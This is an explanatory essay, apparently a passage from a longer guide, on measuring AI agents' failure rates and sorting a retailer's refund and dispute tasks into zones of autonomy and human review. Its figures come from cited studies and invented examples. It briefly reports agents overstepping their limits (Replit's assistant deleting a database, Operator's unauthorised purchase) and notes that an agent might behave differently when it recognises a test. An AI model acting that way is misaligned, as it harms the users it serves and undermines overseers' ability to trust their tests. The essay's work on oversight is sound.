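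Until someone publishes such figures, people have to rely on opinions. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is sceptical of Sumner's engineering. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalls that Sumner early on attempted problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, and that Sumner learned a great deal this way but produced mediocre results. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Sumner's employer sells the model and the port moved Bun away from Kelley's language.

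### Larger records of agents' code

A whole company's output is better evidence than one project, because it includes routine work and changes that went badly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. AI eventually wrote about 90% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. Output per developer roughly doubled. When the researchers adjusted for author, month and size, they found that the company had accepted AI-written changes as often as others.

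The number of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, is a rough measure of failures. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts therefore made up a smaller share of all changes, even though their number rose. Whether that is better or worse depends on how much harm a bad change does.

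The revert rate also misses many failures. Developers may repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, and they won't revert a fault they haven't noticed. They may have become less likely to notice faults, because the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Where people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments than on other changes, and the changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. So the stable revert rate reflects the work of both the agents and their reviewers, and it may be partly due to less thorough checking.

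In the study, AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts. This means that people more often wrote the changes that undid earlier work, but we can't tell from this result whose work they were undoing.

Records from other organisations show a similar decline in checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period it studied, 17% of their pull requests showed traceable use of AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. The rest include an unknown number of changes made with AI, because AI use doesn't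 always leave a trace.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests in open-source projects by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Reviews of AI-written code can also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

None of these three sources gives a failure rate. A change that nobody reviewed may be good, but its acceptance is little evidence that it works. OpenAI's success rates for its own research tasks are more informative here because they measure outcomes on work that staff actually delegated.

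### How much autonomy users allow

People who work with an agent every day may stop checking it because they have found it reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers use through the company's API. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

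This may well reflect good experiences, but there are other explanations. Suppose an agent works well for half of the people who try it, and the other half give up within a month. Nearly everyone who remains will trust it, although the agent hasn't improved. Users also learn which tasks to give it. A developer who approves everything on small repairs and keeps database changes for herself has good reason to trust the agent, but only with small repairs. Some people may also get tired of clicking "approve".

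Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. In support, it cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That is a weak argument for leaving the agent alone on such tasks, since it would fail at half of them. Users who give it shorter tasks, or check its work as they go, may have judged its reliability correctly.

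### Incidents without a count of uses

Failures attract attention too, and they can mislead in the opposite direction. The database that Replit's assistant deleted is one example. To get from such incidents to a failure rate, we need two more numbers:

known incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures that become known

If every deletion became known, one deletion in a million similar sessions with the assistant would suggest a rate of about one in a million, and one in 10,000 sessions would suggest about one in 10,000. If only one deletion in ten became known, the second estimate would rise to about one in 1,000. The same uncertainty applies to the unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator.

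Crash data from driverless cars show why measuring a system's failure rate requires knowing how much it was used. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's crashes were, or may have been, serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. This doesn't prove that Cruise had a higher rate of serious crashes per mile, because a company that avoids minor bumps will also have a high share of serious crashes. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, since no national rule requires companies to report their mileage and the others published little or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types.

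When the number of uses is known, even one incident can be informative. Suppose a driverless fleet kills someone within its first three million miles. If the fleet were as safe as the average American driver, the chance of a death that early would be only about 3%, so the crash would be evidence that it is less safe. One death in 300 million miles would be fewer than the three expected from human drivers. A company may still be right to stop its cars after a single death if the investigation finds a fault that could easily cause another.

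A rising number of incidents can also be misleading when use is growing. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. At a constant crash rate per mile, the number of crashes would have risen about 280-fold.

The retailer can estimate the agent's failure rate better than outsiders can, because its own system records how many requests the agent handles. Its staff could find unreported failures by checking a random sample of completed requests against the written failure criterion. If they found no failures in 299 requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1%. That bound would apply only to that version of the agent, with the requests it received and the human help it had.

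## How to sort tasks into trusted zones

An agent that fails on at most 1% of all requests may still be too unreliable to do some kinds of work alone. Account closures make up 5% of requests, so an agent that handled everything else perfectly could close the wrong account one time in five and still fail on only 1% of requests overall. The retailer therefore has to decide about each kind of work separately. It can divide the work into groups, set a limit on the failure rate for each group, test the agent against each limit, and use the results to decide how closely people supervise the agent in each group.

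### Four zones

A trusted zone is a defined set of tasks for which the evidence supports a stated degree of autonomy. The retailer can manage with three such degrees and a fourth zone for work the agent never touches:

| Zone | What happens to a request |
|---|---|
| Runs unattended | The agent acts. Staff look at cases only in periodic retests. |
| Runs with spot checks | The agent acts. Staff check a random share of cases soon afterwards and correct any mistakes. |
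| Needs approval | The agent proposes an action. A person decides before it takes effect. |
| Not used | Staff do the work. The agent has no access to the tools for it. |

Published scales of autonomy resemble these zones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts one with five levels, from a user who directs every action to a user who can only monitor. Such scales describe how an agent relates to its user, but these zones classify tasks, so one agent can work in several zones on the same day.

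An organisation may give an agent autonomy on tasks where it tests well, but it doesn't have to. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) holds that an agent's autonomy should not exceed the accountability its organisation is prepared to accept. For example, the retailer might keep the agent away from the accounts of customers who have died, however well it performs.

Approval protects customers only if people read what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore classifies a system by its approval log rather than by what the software settings require. If the log shows that staff accept proposals by reflex, the system moves to a more autonomous tier.

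### Features that can mark a boundary

The retailer needs to know a request's zone before the agent starts work. It can therefore define zones only by what is visible at that point, such as the type of request, the sum involved, and whether the customer gave an order number. "Disputes in which the customer is lying" would not work as a zone, because nobody knows which disputes belong in it until someone has investigated them.

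Ordinary software should sort the tasks, because the agent may misjudge which requests are easy. The zone should also determine the agent's permissions. For example, a customer who wants a small refund may ask at the end of her message to close her account, and an agent working on refunds should not have the tool to do that.

Staff can group requests by how much harm a failure would do, whether they could undo it, and whether anyone would notice it. Spot checks make sense only if staff can recognise a failure and reverse it in time. A misdirected refund may be recoverable within a few days, but a closed account isn't. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on what the tool does and what a rollback costs, not on who authorised the action. A person's approval therefore doesn't make an account closure reversible.

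The retailer therefore separates small refunds by whether the customer gives an order number. If there is one, software can easily catch a wrong amount by comparing the payment with the order record. But if the customer sends only one line about a broken mug, the agent may refund the wrong order without anyone noticing.

### Setting limits from costs

Approval takes staff time, so it is worth paying for only if it prevents enough damage. Suppose a review costs $2 and catches a failure that would have cost $40. Reviewing 100 requests costs $200, the same as five failures. The break-even failure rate is therefore 5%, and in general it is

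cost of a review / (share of failures that reviewers catch × cost of a failure)

If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the break-even rate rises to 6.25% because review is less useful, even though the agent is no safer.

With invented costs, the retailer's groups look like this:

| Group | Requests a month | Cost of a review | Cost of a failure | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds, order number given | 6,000 | $2 | $40 | 5% |
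| Small refunds, no order number | 1,000 | $2 | $40 | 5% |
| Large refunds | 2,000 | $4 | $160 | 2.5% |
| Hard disputes | 500 | $10 | $400 | 2.5% |
| Account closures | 500 | $2 | $2,000 | 0.1% |

The manager should compare these rates with the upper bound on the failure rate, not the observed rate, as in Zhao's billing example. One failure in 59 small refunds is an observed rate of 1.7%, well below 5%. But the upper bound is 7.8%, so the evidence doesn't yet justify dropping the review.

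Break-even rates are based on average losses. The retailer should set a stricter limit where a single failure could ruin the business or do harm that money can't repair. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' advice to base the required reliability on how much autonomy the agent has.

### How many trials each group needs

For simplicity, the retailer applies the same 2.5% limit to all four groups of refunds and disputes, although small refunds could have a looser one. The formula for a clean record gives an upper bound on the failure rate of just under 2.5% after 119 trials without a failure.

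That is enough for one group, but four tests give the retailer four chances to be wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that K independent tests, each with an error probability of δ, have a combined error probability of about Kδ. With four tests at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 19%. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error probability among the four tests, so each must meet 98.75% confidence. Each group then needs 174 clean trials.

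The larger number is appropriate if someone, such as a director approving the whole arrangement, relies on all four claims at once. If the retailer decides about each group separately and accepts a 5% risk of error each time, 119 trials are enough.

Requiring zero failures in all four groups makes the retailer even more likely to reject a good agent. An agent that fails once in a thousand requests has only a 50% chance of passing all four tests. If the retailer instead plans 253 trials per group and allows one failure in each group, it gets the same protection against bad agents, and the good agent has a 90% chance of passing all four.

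Account closures have a 0.1% limit, which takes 2,995 clean trials to meet, or six months' worth of closures. Having a reviewer approve all 500 closures a month costs only $1,000, so removing the reviewer would save little, and closures stay under approval. It may be better to change the action itself. If the retailer suspended accounts for 30 days before deleting them, and this cut the cost of a mistake to $40, the break-even rate would rise to 5% and 59 clean trials would be enough.

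### Where the ten disputes end up

Until there is further testing, every group of tasks needs approval. The ten successes give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for disputes, more than ten times the limit, and that bound assumes a random sample. The staff picked the hardest cases, so the successes count towards the required trials only if the agent does at least as well on ordinary disputes. These successes don't change the zone of any other group.

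Still, the ten successes do justify letting the agent propose decisions on live disputes. If it had failed on most of them, reading its proposals would have wasted the reviewers' time. Under approval, each request that a reviewer judges by the written failure criterion also becomes a trial. A month of work contains more than enough cases to draw 253 at random from each group. Suppose the results are these:

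| Group | Failures in 253 trials | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Small refunds, order number given | 0 | Spot checks |
| Small refunds, no order number | 4 | Approval |
| Large refunds | 1 | Spot checks |
| Hard disputes | 9 | Approval |
| Account closures | Not tested | Approval |

The broken mug belongs with the disputes because, although four failures are an observed rate of only 1.6%, the upper bound at 98.75% confidence is 4.4%. An agent that fails at the 3.6% rate observed for disputes would still resolve ten in a row about 69% of the time, so the manager's original result was not surprising.

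### Boundaries drawn after the results

The manager may notice that all four failures involved gifts and propose requiring approval for gifts and spot checks for everything else. That could well be a good boundary, but the manager can't use the same 253 trials to confirm it.

Suppose the agent fails on 4% of requests in every product category. The retailer tests 20 requests in each of 20 categories. Each category has a 44% chance of showing no failures, so about nine of them will show none. If the retailer pools those nine, it has 180 trials without a failure and an apparent upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate. This bound is below the true rate of 4% because the retailer picked only the categories that happened to show no failures.

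The retailer can fix this by running a new test on fresh requests, as with the supplier who shows only the best of ten versions. Alternatively, it can list every candidate boundary beforehand and divide the permitted error among them. With 20 candidate categories and a 2.5% limit, each category would need its own 237 clean trials.

### Sorting case by case

Fixed groups are crude because the agent may handle most disputes well and a few badly. If the doubtful ones could be identified in advance, only those would need a person. Selective prediction uses a confidence score to identify them. The system acts when the score is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Raising the threshold makes the automated decisions more accurate but leaves more work for people.

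Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a confidence score for a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. Their predictor uses the model's internal activations after it has written an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The model answered about 81% of the test questions correctly. At the standard threshold, the system accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were correct. It therefore automated about 65% of the questions.

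Asking the model to rate its own confidence worked badly. Its ratings took only eight values over 10,705 answers, and at the same threshold the system accepted almost everything, including most of the wrong answers. Yet the ratings were better calibrated than the trained predictor's by a common measure. As with the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, confidence that matched accuracy on average didn't help to pick out the wrong answers.

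Alves and Vermeersch, of the company Egen AI, say they do not guarantee the error rate of accepted answers. About 98% of their questions ask for a fact contained in a given passage. On the remaining 164 questions, the predictor was no better than asking a model to judge the answer, though this is a small sample.

Other predictors work before the model has written anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on the activations that a question produces in the model. Across maths and coding tests, their linear predictors gave a question the model gets right a higher score than one it gets wrong 64% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

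The predictors worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised maths accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the predictor's score from 78% to 64%. A more complex predictor recovered most of the loss in that test. The activations also predicted how hard students find a question better than they predicted the model's own chance of success. The model wrote more on questions that students find hard, even when it could solve them, so a long train of thought is a poor reason to send a case for review.

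These scores rank cases, which helps in deciding what to check first, but they don't guarantee a maximum failure rate among the accepted cases. Lugoloobi and colleagues also did not test whether a predictor trained on maths works on code. A retailer would have to train a predictor on its own refunds, which requires access to the model's activations, and then test the accepted cases like any other group.

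### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration does come with a mathematical guarantee. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, applies it to systems whose inner workings are hidden:

1. Put each of n randomly chosen questions to the system ten times, and rank its different answers by how often they occur.
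2. Find the highest-ranked acceptable answer to each question. Its rank is the question's score, so a score of 1 means that the most common answer was right.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted probability of a miss.
4. For a new question, give that many of the top-ranked answers.

With 99 questions and an α of 5%, the score to use is the 95th lowest. If it is 1, the system gives only its most common answer, and if it is 2, it gives the top two. The method works when the checked questions and the new one come from the same source in no special order. The new question's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it is no higher than the 95th checked score at least 95% of the time.

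This guarantees that the set of answers contains an acceptable one with the stated probability. A set of two may help a person who can choose between them, but an agent issuing a refund has to act on one. Sometimes no set is large enough. On a coding test with a target of 90%, the sets for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 contained a working program only 71% of the time. For about 27% of the problems, none of the model's 20 attempts worked. In theory, the set would then have to be infinitely large, but in practice the sets contained only answers the model had produced.

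Mouzouni also summarises the result as a "reliability level", which is the number of questions whose most common answer was right, divided by the total number of questions plus one. GPT-4.1 scores 94.6% on primary-school maths and 69.9% on the coding test. Ten successes out of ten would score 10/11, or 91%, but the lower confidence bound on the success rate would be 74%.

Averaged over many samples of ten, the reliability level is slightly below the true success rate, but in any one sample it can easily be too high. A system that is right 80% of the time will get a level above 80% in 38% of samples of ten. For a decision based on one sample, the retailer should therefore use the confidence bound and treat the reliability level as an estimate, although Mouzouni calls the level a lower bound.

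The guarantee also requires the checked cases to resemble future ones. Mouzouni warns that hand-picked difficult cases and later updates to the system can break this condition. The experiments used only single questions. A retailer could ask the agent for ten proposals on the same dispute, but it couldn't let the agent issue the refund ten times.

Controlling the error rate among the cases an agent handles without review is more useful for deciding what it may do alone. *CORA* (2026) aims to limit the rate of harmful actions among those that a phone-app agent carries out. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) certifies a limit on the error rate among the agent runs that a model grades automatically. Because attempts at the same task are correlated, the calculation resamples whole tasks rather than single attempts.

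| Method | What it guarantees | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a confidence score | Nothing beyond the accuracy measured in the test | Any limit on future errors |
| Conformal set of answers | The set contains an acceptable answer with a stated probability, on average | That the top answer is right |
| Risk control on accepted cases | A limit on the error rate among accepted cases | The same limit for every kind of accepted case |
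| Random test of a fixed group | An upper bound on the group's failure rate, at a stated confidence | Anything about subgroups |

### Averages can hide a bad group

Suppose a conformal method guarantees 95% coverage, meaning that 95% of its sets contain an acceptable answer. For the retailer, coverage could be 99% on small refunds, 97% on large ones, 60% on disputes and 66% on closures. The average, weighted by each group's share of the work, is 95%, so the method meets its guarantee.

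*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proves that a group's coverage stays close to the overall figure if, after the method adjusts the scores, the group's scores are distributed much like everyone else's. We have little reason to expect disputes to meet this condition. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in predictions about Alzheimer's disease, coverage for some high-risk groups of patients fell short of the promised level. Calibration that accounted for each patient's subgroup corrected the problem.

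The retailer can do the same by calibrating and testing each group separately, which takes more trials. But Mouzouni cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case. Within disputes, the agent may still get one kind wrong nearly every time.

### Promotion, demotion and expiry

Even after the agent passes the test for a group of tasks, it should gain autonomy on that group in stages. The retailer could let the agent act alone on 5% of the small refunds that come with an order number, about ten a day, and check all of them. If nothing goes wrong, the retailer could raise the share to 25% and then to 100%, checking a random sample. The early stages limit the damage from anything the test missed, such as a payment system that behaves differently when no reviewer is slowing the agent down.

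The retailer should also decide in advance how many failed spot checks will put a group of tasks back under approval. Suppose staff check 150 of these refunds a month and require approval again after the third failure in a month. If the agent fails 0.5% of the time, they will bring back approval unnecessarily in about 4% of months. If its failure rate jumps to 5%, they will bring back approval within a month 98% of the time, and after 12 days on average. By then the agent will have made about 120 wrong refunds, costing $4,800. That is tolerable for small refunds, but a similar number of wrong closures wouldn't be.

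After four months with no failures in 600 checks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5%, and the retailer could let this group run unattended. The retailer should probably keep spot-checking large refunds, because each failure costs four times as much.

Evidence also goes out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies banks and other firms that learn only weeks later whether a payment was fraudulent. Until those outcomes arrive, the records can't rule out any current error rate from 0 to 100%. Firms can narrow that range only by assuming a limit on how fast the error rate can change.

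Deng therefore has managers state such an assumption beforehand. The system automates a group only if

upper bound + (assumed change per month × average age of the evidence in months) ≤ limit

If the failure rate could rise by 0.2 percentage points a month and the evidence is three months old on average, the rate could already be 0.6 points higher than when the agent was tested. To stay within the 2.5% limit, the tests must therefore show a failure rate of at most 1.9%, which would take 229 clean trials instead of 174 for each of the retailer's four groups. After twelve and a half months, the possible rise equals the entire limit, so the old evidence can't support autonomy. Groups without enough recent evidence go back to human review.

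Repeating the decision every month also raises the risk of error. An agent just above the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, and so up to a 46% chance of passing at least once in twelve independent monthly tests. Deng makes the standard stricter with each decision so that the total risk of error never exceeds 5%. On that schedule, ignoring the allowance for age, each of the retailer's four groups would need 193 clean trials in the first month and 390 in the twelfth.

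A change of model, instructions or tools should trigger a new test at once for every group it could affect, and tasks in those groups need approval again until the group passes. If only the groups' shares of the work change, each group's bound still holds and only the overall failure rate needs recalculating. But if the requests within a group change, for example because a marketing campaign brings in customers who write differently, that group needs a new test. Zhao suggests recording the version of the service, a review date and the changes that require reassessment, with light monitoring between full tests.

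### The cost of testing and the problem of small groups

With the invented costs, 253 reviews in each of the four groups come to $4,554, while reviewing every small refund with an order number costs $12,000 a month. Staff would do most of the sampled reviews anyway while the groups are under approval. Taking the trials from live work also gives some protection against an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

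The continuing audits are a more serious drawback. Deng tested the method on three sets of financial data with simulated audits, assuming constant error rates. It automated 84%, 67% and 81% of cases, but staff still had to look at 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases because they also audited roughly 10%, 20% and 30% of the automated ones. Too few audits delay a group's approval to run automatically, while too many use up the staff time that automation was meant to save.

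Small groups also take a long time to test. If ten gift-card refunds arrive each month, collecting 119 trials without a failure takes a year, and some of the evidence will be out of date by then. Zhao suggests partial pooling, which estimates a small group's failure rate using data from similar groups as well as its own. Suppose experience with other refunds counts as 100 trials with one failure. If the agent then fails on two of 20 gift-card refunds, the pooled estimate is 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of the raw 10%.

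That pooled estimate is more stable, but it is better only if gift-card refunds resemble other refunds. If the agent mishandles them for a reason specific to gift cards, pooling hides the difference that the retailer needs to see. It is simpler to keep gift-card refunds under approval indefinitely, since approving ten a month costs the retailer $20.

### Graders who make mistakes

Every trial needs someone or something to judge the outcome. In Mouzouni's coding experiment, a language model that couldn't run the programs approved 91.5% of GPT-4.1's answers, although only about 65% passed the tests. Running more trials would not have corrected that error.

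If the retailer knows how often its grader is wrong, it can adjust the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the formula

adjusted limit = F + (T − F) × limit

where T is the share of real failures that the grader flags and F is the share of good outcomes that it flags by mistake. With a T of 90% and an F of 2%, the 2.5% limit becomes 4.2%, so the retailer has to show that the grader flags fewer than 4.2% of outcomes. A zero-failure test is hopeless with this grader, because even a perfect agent would have only a 3% chance of getting through 174 trials without a flag.

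A lenient grader does more harm. If it catches only 60% of real failures and never flags a good outcome, the limit falls to 1.5%, and each group needs 290 clean trials instead of 174. A retailer that didn't know the grader was lenient would stop at 174 and promote agents that fail too often.

To estimate T and F, experts have to judge some of the outcomes that the model graded. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of these expert judgements with a much larger set that only the model has graded. Zhao adds that comparing several model graders isn't enough, because they may all share the same bias. The final bound should also include the uncertainty in the estimates of T and F.

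A good agent rarely fails, so the experts may find hardly any failures from which to estimate T. Staff can plant known errors among the cases, such as refunds to the wrong order, and count how many the grader catches. Planting errors also shows whether the people who approve disputes and closures are still reading them. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own, which would make the estimate of T too high.
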